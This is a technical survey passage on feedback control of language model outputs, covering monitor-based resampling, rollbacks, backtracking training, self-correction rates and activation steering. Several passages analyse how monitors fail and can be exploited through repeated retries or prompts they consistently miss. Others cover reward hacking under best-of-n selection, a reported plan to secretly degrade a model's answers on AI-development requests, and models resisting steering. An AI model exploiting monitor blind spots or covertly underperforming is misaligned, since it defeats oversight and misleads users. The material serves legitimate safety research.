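The simplest loop lets the model finish its response, passes it to a monitor, and samples again if the monitor flags it. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of bad responses and 5% of good ones. The table compares two prompts, one that produces 10% bad responses and one that produces 90%.

| | 10% bad | 90% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is good and passes | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Draft is bad and passes | 1.0% | 9.0% |
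| Monitor rejects the draft | 13.5% | 81.5% |
| Bad share of accepted responses | 1.2% | 49% |
| Average number of draws | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Chance of four rejections in a row | 0.03% | 44% |

When the monitor accepts a response, the odds that the response is bad are divided by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. With this same monitor, nearly all accepted responses to one prompt are good, but on the riskier prompt, where the odds start at nine to one, about half are still bad.

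This calculation doesn't depend on the number of draws, so extra retries can't improve the accepted responses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same limit for any monitor that makes mistakes. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong also rises as the model's success rate falls.

Extra retries can increase the number of bad answers that reach users. On the riskier prompt, a system that refuses after one rejected draft releases a bad answer 9% of the time. Allowing up to four drafts raises this to 27%, and allowing unlimited drafts raises it to 49%. Good answers also become more common, but only because the system refuses less often. If the system released the last of four rejected drafts instead of refusing, 71% of all answers would be bad, because over 99% of rejected drafts on this prompt are bad.

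Each retry draws from the same distribution, so the fifth is no more likely to pass than the first, however clearly the monitor detects the error. In control terms, the actuator is saturated. If the monitor keeps rejecting samples, the loop has to change something else, such as the prompt, the strength of a steering vector or the model.

*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that uses the score of one draft to change the next. After each draft, it uses the gradient of the score to suggest a better token for every position. The suggested tokens may not form a fluent sentence, so the model writes a new draft with a penalty on tokens whose meaning is far from the suggestion. A heavier penalty gives more control but less fluent text. After several rounds, the method returns the draft with the highest score. Pynadath and Zhang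 report that it controlled sentiment, toxicity and keywords better than competing methods, in about half the time and with comparable or better fluency.

### Monitors that repeat their mistakes

The table assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. In practice, drafts written for the same prompt resemble each other, and a monitor tends to make the same mistake on all of them.

A monitor can flag drafts by mistake even when the model always answers a harmless prompt well. If each draft has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, the monitor will reject four drafts in a row about six times in a million. But if the monitor objects to a topic, it may reject every draft on 5% of harmless prompts, and those prompts will never be answered, however many retries the system allows.

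Missed faults can cluster in the same way. Suppose the monitor misses every bad draft on a tenth of the riskier prompts and catches every bad draft on the rest. On the prompts where it misses them, about 90% of released answers are bad. On the others, only good drafts can pass and they are rare, so all four drafts are rejected 67% of the time, compared with 44% when errors are independent. Fewer bad answers get through overall than in the independent case, but an attacker who finds a prompt where the monitor fails can use it repeatedly.

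Checking each draft several times helps only if the checks fail independently. With three independent checks and a majority vote, the share of bad outputs on the riskier prompt would fall from 49% to 20%. If the monitor gets the same drafts wrong every time, the share stays at 49%.

Repeating the check can also lower accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example with two kinds of wrong answer. Persuasive ones make up 60% of the wrong answers and pass each check with a probability of 75%, while the rest pass with a probability of 5%. A single check lets through 47% of all wrong answers. A majority vote over many checks lets through 60%, because the persuasive ones now always pass. If 40% of the model's answers are right and the monitor accepts 90% of those, voting lowers the best achievable accuracy from 56.1% to 50.0%.

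### When to check

A monitor can check the prompt before the model writes anything. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) tests whether a prompt affects the model's gradients in the way that known harmful prompts do. If it does, the method inserts the opening words of a refusal and lets the model continue from there. On a dataset of real user prompts, it wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless prompts and let through 27.3% of harmful ones. An earlier defense let through only 7.4% of harmful prompts but refused 62.9% of harmless ones.

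A check like this adds less than 20 milliseconds. Its guarantee covers the inserted words, but the system is open loop because it does not measure what the model writes after them.

Waiting for the whole response gives the monitor the most evidence, but rejecting it discards the good sentences along with the bad. Suppose a response has 20 sentences and each has a 10% chance of being bad. Only 12% of drafts would be clean, so even with a perfect monitor, the system would generate an average of 8.2 drafts, or about 165 sentences, to get a clean one. Checking and replacing one sentence at a time would take about 22 sentences.

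*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a model's output one claim at a time. It treats a claim as complete when the model gives a high probability to a period or a line break and the claim has reached a minimum length. A guardrail model then scores the text so far. If the text isn't safe enough, *C-SafeGen* deletes the latest claim and the model tries again. It keeps the stored computations for approved text, so it never has to process that text twice.

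C-SafeGen can also detect saturation by comparing the number of tokens the model has generated with the length of the text it has kept. When the gap grows too large, it adds noise to the model's stored activations to make the next attempts more varied. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds per prompt, or under 5 with the stored computations, while choosing the safest of ten complete responses took over 40. C-SafeGen's responses also had a lower average risk score.

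Kang and colleagues also use a sample of outputs to calculate an upper limit on risk. The limit applies to the risk score that a guardrail model assigns, so it isn't independent evidence of safety if the same guardrail triggers the deletions.

### How far to go back

Kang and colleagues state a theorem that replacing claims one at a time gives the same distribution of responses as redrawing whole responses until one passes. This is false in general. Suppose a response has two claims, and the model chooses A or B as the first claim with equal probability. Both are acceptable, but the second claim is bad 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B.

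With a perfect monitor, resampling whole responses would leave only 10% of accepted responses starting with A, because most drafts that start with A fail. C-SafeGen rolls back only to the end of the opening, so half of the accepted responses still start with A.

The choice between a short rollback and redrawing the whole response affects safety when the monitor makes mistakes. With the monitor from the resampling example, 49% of responses that keep opening A end badly, compared with 1.2% of those that keep B, for an average of 25%. Redrawing whole responses would leave 9.5% bad. A short rollback saves computation but can leave the model with an opening that usually leads to a bad response.

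*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) addresses a related problem in value-guided sampling, where small errors in the value estimates can build up from step to step. Its algorithm, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on a tree of partial responses. Ordinary guided sampling can only move down the tree by adding text, but VGB can also move back up and leave a branch that an inaccurate estimate made look promising. The paper proves that this backtracking limits the growth of errors.

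Very short rollbacks can be enough when the fault is local. Cruz (2026), in *ATLAS-RTC*, controls whether a model produces correctly formatted data for other software, such as the instructions an agent sends to a search tool. At every token, the controller estimates the risk of a formatting error from the uncertainty of the next-token distribution, the probability on invalid tokens and a small trained classifier. Its response becomes stronger as the risk rises:

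1. Do nothing.
2. Raise the probabilities of suitable tokens.
3. Lower the sampling temperature.
4. Block invalid tokens.
5. Delete the last few tokens and regenerate them with stronger controls.

The controller intervenes at structural points, such as brackets and field names, and leaves the model free to write the contents. It rolled back about 0.8 times per run and never by more than three tokens.

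With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the share of correctly formatted records rose from 56.7% to 76.7%. For tool instructions, the results varied widely.

| Tool | Success without control | Success with control |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.0% | 96.7% |
| Database query | 45.0% | 78.3% |
| Send email | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 20.6% | 58.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 28.3% as the average without control, but the figures for the three tools average to 20.6%.

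The search instructions failed because the model began with a remark such as "Sure", which the controller could easily prevent. Most email instructions failed because they lacked a required field, and the controller can't supply missing content. Generating the email instructions took more than twice as long with the controller, so the loop kept making useless corrections. Cruz suggests that strict enforcement exposed omissions that ordinary generation sometimes avoided by chance. But both conditions used the same test, so the controller's interventions probably prevented the successes that ordinary generation achieved.

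The experiments compare the controller only with unconstrained generation. A fixed grammar that blocks invalid tokens at every step might also have removed the opening "Sure", so the results do not show that the measurements and graduated responses were necessary.

### Training a model to retract text

In the methods above, separate software decides what to delete. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to decide this itself. When the model detects something harmful in its own output, it produces a label for the type of harm and a command to go back a given number of tokens. The software running the model removes those tokens from the reply and shows the user what the model writes next. To remove harmful words before the user sees them, the software has to hold back a small amount of text, which adds a delay.

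The retracted words disappear from the user's screen but stay in the model's context. This lets the model take its mistake into account, although the retracted words can also keep influencing the text that follows.

Sel and colleagues first insert harmful passages into good answers and train the model to retract them and continue with the original text. The model then practices on its own outputs, and another language model acts as critic:

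| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe response with no retraction | +1.0 |
| Necessary retraction followed by a safe and useful continuation | +1.0 |
| Necessary retraction followed by a poor continuation | −0.2 |
| Unnecessary retraction | −0.5 |
| Harmful text with no retraction | −1.0 |

On harmful requests taken from a collection of user chats, the training reduced the rate of harmful responses from 24–28% to 1–2% across five small Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. An attack designed to suppress the retraction command did no better than the same attack without that feature.

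Sel and colleagues also separated the effect of retraction from that of training. The original model gave harmful responses 24% of the time and the trained model 1%. The rate rose to 18% when they prevented the trained model from issuing the command, and to 7% when they blocked the command only in the middle of replies. Most of the benefit therefore came from corrections during generation, though blocking a command that the model had learned to rely on may exaggerate the difference.

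Training still reduced harmful responses to between 2% and 4% when the critic was right only 82% of the time, compared with about 98% for the original critic. The critic is used only during training, so its individual mistakes don't reach users directly, as a runtime monitor's do. However, the model then has to detect its own errors, and nothing external checks whether it has.

### When a higher score means worse text

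A threshold accepts a response if its score is high enough. *Best-of-n* sampling instead draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so any flaw in the score has more influence on the choice as *n* grows.

Suppose 99% of drafts have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer measures it perfectly. The remaining 1% are worthless but contain something that makes the scorer rate them 1.

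| Drafts | Average score of the chosen draft | Average true quality | Chosen draft is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 26% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 63% |

True quality peaks at nine or ten drafts and then falls, but the score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the score would keep adding drafts.

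*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which an imperfect score makes this decline inevitable. It proposes HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the setting at which further optimization stops helping. Finding that setting requires some measure of true quality, at least during tuning, because the score alone doesn't show where true quality peaks.

Strong guidance has the same effect on single tokens. If a bad token with a probability of 1% is mistakenly given a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0.5, a tilt with *λ* = 2 raises its probability to 2.7%, and a tilt with *λ* = 10 raises it to 60%. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 leaves it at 1%, because scoring above the threshold doesn't increase a token's weight.

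Einbinder and colleagues found signs of this drawback in their experiments. When a response would have been safe without intervention, tilting and the other competing methods made it less safe and less helpful. These methods intervened on every response, so errors in the score could do damage more often.

### Switching to a weaker model

A system that can't get an acceptable answer from one model can hand the request to another. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Because Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could help someone cause serious damage, Anthropic sent requests on some topics to its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tuned the safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

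Switching to a weaker model changes the plant without changing the correction. It limits the damage a missed attack could do through the stronger model, and harmless users still get an answer. Giving them an answer matters because most flags may be false when misuse is rare. If one session in 1,000 involved misuse and the monitor had the error rates from the resampling example, 98% of flagged sessions would be harmless. Anthropic's 5% figure doesn't show the real proportion.

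Safeguards can block a request before the model responds or interrupt a response partway through. Blocking based on the request alone is open-loop control, while interrupting is closer to feedback because the text written so far can trigger it.

Users can also retry, and someone who gets 20 independent attempts against a monitor that misses 10% of bad requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. According to its support page, Anthropic charges for some requests that its safeguards block before any output, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charges only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

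False positives remained a problem after launch. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to answer requests about developing frontier AI models less effectively, without telling users. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, it would have reduced the model's effectiveness through prompt changes, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic reversed the policy. When a correction is hidden, users see only a worse answer, so they don't know to rephrase a harmless request or report the mistake,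 and the developer loses a source of information about its monitor's errors.

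## When the model corrects itself or resists the correction

In most of the loops described so far, the controller is separate from the model. But a model can revise its own text, either unprompted or at a user's request. An outside loop then acts on a plant that already contains a controller, which may have a different setpoint.

In the simplest self-correcting loop, a model receives its own answer with a prompt to revise it, perhaps several times. The same model is then the plant, the controller and the sensor, because nothing else checks whether the answer is right.

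### A two-state model of self-revision

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), describe this loop with two states, correct and incorrect, and two rates. The *error correction rate*, ECR, is the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer. The *error introduction rate*, EIR, is the chance that it spoils a right one. If a fraction *A* of answers is correct, the fraction after one revision is

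*A′* = *A*(1 − EIR) + (1 − *A*) ECR

The change is (1 − *A*) ECR − *A* · EIR, which is positive only if

ECR / EIR > *A* / (1 − *A*)

The right-hand side is the odds that an answer is already correct. A more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, so it needs a higher ratio.

Suppose accuracy is 80%, ECR is 20% and EIR is 10%. The ratio of the rates is 2 and the odds are 4, so revision should do harm. Out of 100 answers, it fixes 4 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, which lowers accuracy to 76%. Further rounds give 73.2% and 71.2%, and accuracy approaches

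ECR / (ECR + EIR) = 66.7%

A model that started at 50% would climb to the same level, about 67%, and settle there. The rule therefore amounts to revising only while accuracy is below that level. If the setpoint is 100%, the loop has a steady-state error of 33 points, which extra rounds can't remove.

Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy has settled. At 66.7% accuracy, each round changes 6.7 answers in 100 from right to wrong and another 6.7 from wrong to right. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* reports that self-correction makes models waver between answers. *CyberCorrect* (2026) therefore measures oscillation and overshoot as well as final accuracy, and its controller can return to an earlier answer when a revision overshoots.

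### Measured rates

Liu and Meng tested models on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Self-revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, left o4-mini unchanged, and lowered accuracy for GPT-5 and four others. These results cover eight models, although the abstract gives seven. An EIR of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not.

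A limit that low is plausible for a very accurate model. At 95% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 19 to 1, so even an EIR of 0.5% requires an ECR of 9.5%. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at this accuracy no ECR can make up for an EIR above 1/19, or 5.3%.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models and found that less accurate models can tolerate a much higher EIR. The table uses Zhang's counts for school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

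| Model and test | Accuracy before | ECR | EIR | ECR/EIR | Odds to beat | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | 86.1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.5 | 6.1 | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | 88.2% |

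The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, while the larger model's fell by 1.1, because the smaller model had started with much lower accuracy.

The large gain may not reflect better reasoning. An accuracy of 17.4% is surprisingly low for this model on school mathematics. Zhang counts a response as wrong if the scoring software can't find an answer in it, so a revision that only puts the answer in the required format counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that such formatting effects account for most of the apparent benefit or harm from self-correction in small and medium-sized models.

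Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports more favorable results. With its models pooled, self-correction improved results on every benchmark and removed an average of 65.66% of errors on SAT questions. One exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which got worse at the word-association game Codenames, where it revised its answers unusually often. Whether self-revision helps depends on the task, the starting accuracy and the prompt.

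### Changing the prompt or adding a sensor

Liu and Meng tested a prompt that tells the model to verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, this reduced EIR from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. At a constant EIR of 2%, a model can lose at most 2 points per round, so the original loss would have taken at least four rounds. The prompt made little difference to models whose EIR was already below 0.5%, as the two-state model predicts.

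Other prompts lower accuracy. Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ and found that all of them lowered average accuracy across 11 models. A neutral request lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to switch answers made models change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, found that asking Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from round to round.

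An outside sensor can also reduce EIR. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models that were told whether their first answer was right, but not what the correct answer was. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, and accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided reflection. However, they often failed to find a better answer after being told that their first was wrong. Liu and Meng similarly conclude that prompts can prevent harm by lowering EIR, but that real gains need a higher ECR, which probably requires training.

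Models are especially bad at detecting their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models could correct an error presented as someone else's but often missed the same error in their own text. It puts the rate of this blind spot at 64.5%.

A system can also decide case by case whether to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to make this choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. With Qwen 2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of causal reasoning, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder left accuracy at 56.1%, although revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on fresh data.

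### Whether the rates stay constant

The rule for a single revision is arithmetic, so it always holds for the answers on which the rates were measured. *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), another version of Liu and Meng's paper, defines ECR and EIR separately for each round. Predicting many rounds from one measurement also requires assuming that the rates stay the same.

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for that assumption. They derived the same equations under different names, measured the rates in one round, and predicted accuracy over five. The predictions closely matched the results on the combinations of models and tests they tried. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged to the same level each time. But their procedure shows the model only its latest answer, which makes each round resemble the one before.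 A longer conversation may behave differently.

The average rates can change even if the chance of fixing each answer does not. Suppose half of the wrong answers are slips, which a revision fixes 40% of the time, and half are misconceptions, which it never fixes. ECR is 20% in the first round. Six slips then remain for every ten misconceptions, so ECR for the remaining original errors falls to 15% in the second round.

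The rates do seem to change in some loops. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became worse at recognizing the correct answers still in the loop, which would raise EIR. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, revisions after the first added almost no new information. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) found that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors, so a designer can't assume that ECR will stay the same after switching to a stronger model.

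Reitich shows how much the rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones depend on what the model sees. In one experiment, models solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's solution. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. With Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones. In another test, Llama broke 28 of 357 working programs when it revised them, and 100 when it also received material from Mistral.

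ECR and EIR also depend on how difficult the questions are. Reitich used average rates to predict accuracy on sets of problems of equal difficulty, and the predictions were off by 7.1 points on average. Measuring the rates separately for each difficulty reduced the average error to 3.8 points. A designer therefore has to measure both rates with the same prompt, context and kind of question that the loop will use.

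### Restarts during steering

A model may also correct itself unprompted while an outside system is steering it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet. As each model answered, the researchers added the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question to the model's activations at every token. They kept the steering strength fixed throughout the response, so the steering was open loop.

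In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while steering boosted a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, though the second still mentioned Snell's law, which is from optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in under 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Llama 3.3 70B also recovered in 3.6% of responses when the steering vectors came from Wikipedia articles, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoder features.

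A prompt can make restarts more common. McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. For Llama 3.3 70B, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the prompt, so the prompt made the model restart more often without improving its success rate per restart. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction had the same effect.

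McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features inside the model that responded differently to answers that matched their question and answers that did not. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features of similar activity did not reduce them. This is good evidence that the set contributes to restarts, but not that it detects off-topic text, because about half of the features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text.

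A repeat on 20 new questions provides much weaker evidence. Removing all 26 features cut successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three responses out of about 240 in each condition.

### Detecting the drift and staying on topic

These restarts could be a response to the change in the model's activations or just to its own off-topic text. To distinguish the two, McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the model continue the openings of steered, off-topic responses. The copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, so off-topic text alone can trigger a restart.

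The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of responses to the same questions. However, this comparison used only questions that had produced long off-topic passages, which excludes those where the steered model corrected itself early. The difference in success rates is more convincing. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's, so the steering interfered with the correction itself.

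Another experiment examined how the model stays on topic after a restart, since the steering continues. One explanation is that the model simply follows the relevant text it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of text from the steered model, using 447 cases in which it had recovered:

| Text that the judge scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no prepared opening | 8.7 |
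| Steered continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The prepared opening accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction, which would give the model stronger context, or from internal mechanisms that counteract the steering. But the comparison probably favors the model's own text, because the 447 cases were selected because the model had recovered, while the other continuations were new samples that could go well or badly. Some of the gap may come from this selection, so the scores are weaker evidence of active resistance than they appear.

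Detecting steering does not necessarily help a model counteract it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to report when a steering vector was present. After this training, the models were 4 to 25 percentage points easier to steer on a test of factual knowledge.

The main study also counts only recoveries that include an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried using a judge to detect gradual recovery, but it gave high scores to many responses that a human reader did not think had recovered. They also tuned the strength of each feature until first attempts averaged only 30 out of 100, and for some models they chose the layer that showed the effect best. The rates therefore describe steering under conditions that favor restarts rather than in ordinary use.

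All the features were irrelevant to the question. A model might react differently to steering that makes an answer more polite or less toxic, because the resulting text still answers the question. The study included only one large model, so it is unclear whether size, architecture or training explains why it restarted more often. The newest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so their rates could be quite different.

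### Two controllers acting on one model

McKenzie and colleagues observed a conflict between setpoints, in which the steering pushed the text toward body positions and the model returned to the question. They did not test an outside controller that also reacts. As the model recovered, the signal such a controller measures would fall, and the controller would steer harder.

If both controllers accumulate past errors, control theory predicts a stalemate. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, the outside loop has a target of 0.8 for *p* and the model has a target of 0.2, with equal integral gains. The value settles at 0.5, where the two pushes balance. But each controller still has an error of 0.3, so with *G* = 2, both pushes grow by 0.6 per step until one controller saturates. Nobody has shown that a language model accumulates error in this way.

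A restart is more abrupt and could cause oscillation. Take the controller with *K* = 3 and *G* = 2, which on its own brings *p* smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8. Now suppose the model restarts whenever *p* passes 0.7, which returns *p* to 0.2:

| Step | Steering strength | *p* before any restart | Restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.65 | No |
| 3 | 2.55 | 0.725 | Yes |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.71 | Yes |
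| 5 | 6.3 | 0.83 | Yes |

Each restart gives the controller a new error of 0.6 to add to its total, so the steering grows by 1.2 per step from then on. The usual protection against windup takes effect only once the steering reaches its limit, and the text may have broken down by then. This oscillation is also only a theoretical prediction. Researchers have observed wavering in models that revise their own answers with no outside loop.

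Some evidence suggests that the model's reaction depends on steering strength. When McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths on Llama 3.3 70B, restarts were most common at a moderate one. Weak steering gave the model little to correct, while strong steering made the text too repetitive to recover. A dose-response curve measured only at low strengths would therefore miss the restarts. But each strength had only about 226 responses, and the peak rate of successful restarts was 1.0%, or about two responses. The general pattern is plausible, but the strength at which restarts peak is very uncertain.

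Prokopiou and colleagues ran the closest test of an outside loop, steering music away from its original pitch and then back. When they stopped steering, the pitch returned 36% to 40% of the way. When the feedback controller steered it back, the recovery was 46% for low-pitched pieces and 66% for high-pitched ones. The low-pitched pieces also overshot, ending at 50.2 semitones compared with 57.7 originally, which Prokopiou and colleagues attribute to the model's uneven response to downward steering. Each result comes from ten pieces with two runs each. The return without steering doesn't prove that the model contains a second controller, since *p* in the worked example also drifts back to 0.2 when steering stops.

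A designer can log restarts along with the feedback signal and stop accumulating error when a restart occurs. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that prompts could also suppress restarts where the steering is beneficial. Suppressing them would also remove a possible defense against harmful steering, because the model cannot distinguish it from beneficial steering.

Designers of the outside loop also have to decide how long it should wait before intervening. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent that was searching for flights and selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It typed the airport code there at step 4, recognized the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. Help at step 3 could have saved several steps, but by step 6 it might have interrupted the agent's own recovery. In text generation, an outside monitor that rolls back too early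 could delete the words that would have triggered the model's own correction.

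## Testing whether feedback does better than a fixed correction

A feedback loop needs a sensor, extra computation and careful tuning, and it can interfere with a model's own recovery. It is worth building only if it does better than a simpler fixed correction. Many published comparisons can't show whether feedback itself makes the difference, because they change several things at once. The loop may use a better steering vector than the fixed correction, act at more layers, or steer at a better average strength.

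### What a fair test needs

The loop and the fixed correction should use the same steering vector at the same layers and token positions, so that they differ only in how they set the strength. The tester can then compare the loop with several fixed corrections, each chosen to test a different explanation for the loop's advantage.

| Fixed correction | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The best constant strength found by tuning | The rival was badly tuned |
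| A constant equal to the loop's average strength | The loop steers harder or more gently overall |
| A separate constant for each prompt, equal to the loop's average on that prompt | Each prompt needs its own strength, but the strength need not change during the response |
| A schedule that follows the loop's average rise and fall | Changing the strength over time helps even without measurement |

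A *matched open loop* is a correction that uses the loop's overall average. To find the per-prompt constant, the tester has to run the loop first.

Matching a constant correction to a controller's average strength requires deciding which steps to count. Hashmi and colleagues tested a controller on a diffusion model, where its strength averaged 3.28 over the 32 steps that could affect the text and 3.94 over all 64 steps. They matched the constant to 3.28, and using 3.94 would have made it 20% stronger.

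Even at equal strength, two methods can affect fluency differently. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, point out that adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Across seven models, the direction carried almost all the information about the concepts they tested, but the length affected fluency. At their strongest setting, the model predicted ordinary text best when the activation was 20% longer than before steering. If a feedback loop and a fixed correction change the length differently, one may produce more fluent text for reasons unrelated to feedback.

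Responses that the steering breaks have to be included when calculating the success rate. If a method breaks 40 responses out of 100 and 30 of the other 60 show the target behavior, its success rate is 30%. Excluding the broken responses would raise the rate to 50%, so a method could score higher by breaking the difficult cases.

Finally, the tester needs a measure of success that the controller never reads.

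### Feedback on a diffusion model

Hashmi and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind. They used 400 questions, each about two people from different groups, that lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct response is that the question can't be answered. They asked each question with three orders of the answer options, for 1,200 prompts in all.

The steering was meant to make the model choose a targeted group over another. The main score is the difference between how often the model chose the targeted group and how often it chose the other. Responses that did not begin with an answer letter counted as invalid but stayed in the total. The proportional-integral controller measured the probability of the targeted answer, not the written response or how often the model chose the other group, so the score is a reasonably independent check.

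The table gives the results for LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model with eight billion parameters. All steered conditions used the same vector at the same places.

| Steering | Targeted group | Other group | Can't tell | Invalid | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.0% | 76.3% | 0.0% | 1.8 |
| Tuned constant (4) | 34.8% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 2.3% | 4.6 |
| Matched constant (3.28) | 22.2% | 18.7% | 38.3% | 20.8% | 3.5 |
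| Per-prompt constant, set before steering | 26.4% | 21.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% | 4.8 |
| Per-prompt constant, set with hindsight | 35.2% | 26.8% | 24.5% | 13.4% | 8.4 |
| Feedback | 30.4% | 13.8% | 48.1% | 7.8% | 16.7 |

The loop produced by far the largest gap, because it made the model choose the targeted group more often while barely changing how often it chose the other. The tuned constant and the hindsight constant raised choices of the targeted group even more, but they also made the model choose the other group far more often, so they mainly stopped it from saying that it couldn't tell.

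The result also holds on questions that were not used for tuning. Hashmi and colleagues chose the controller's settings on 100 of the 400 questions, and the gap on the other 300 was 16.2 points. Three other samples of 400 questions gave gaps between 15.0 and 17.7 points.

### Why one strength did not suit every prompt

The loop's average steering strength ranged from 2.2 to 4.1 for the middle 80% of prompts. It was lower on prompts where the model already leaned toward the targeted answer. In 78% of responses, the loop reduced the strength at least once as the probability rose.

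Suppose one prompt needs a correction of strength 2 and the model's output breaks down above 3, while another prompt needs 4 and the output breaks down above 5. No fixed strength works for both, but a feedback loop can apply 2 to the first and 4 to the second. If the output broke down above 3 for both prompts, feedback could not help the second one either. Feedback therefore has an advantage when prompts differ both in the strength they need and in the strength at which the output breaks down.

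Hashmi and colleagues use this argument to explain the matched constant's poor result, saying it was too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. The rates of invalid responses don't fit that explanation well. The matched constant of 3.28 made 20.8% of responses invalid, while the stronger constant of 4 made only 2.3% invalid, so too much steering can't be the only cause. The loop produced far fewer invalid responses than the matched constant but more than three times as many as the tuned one.

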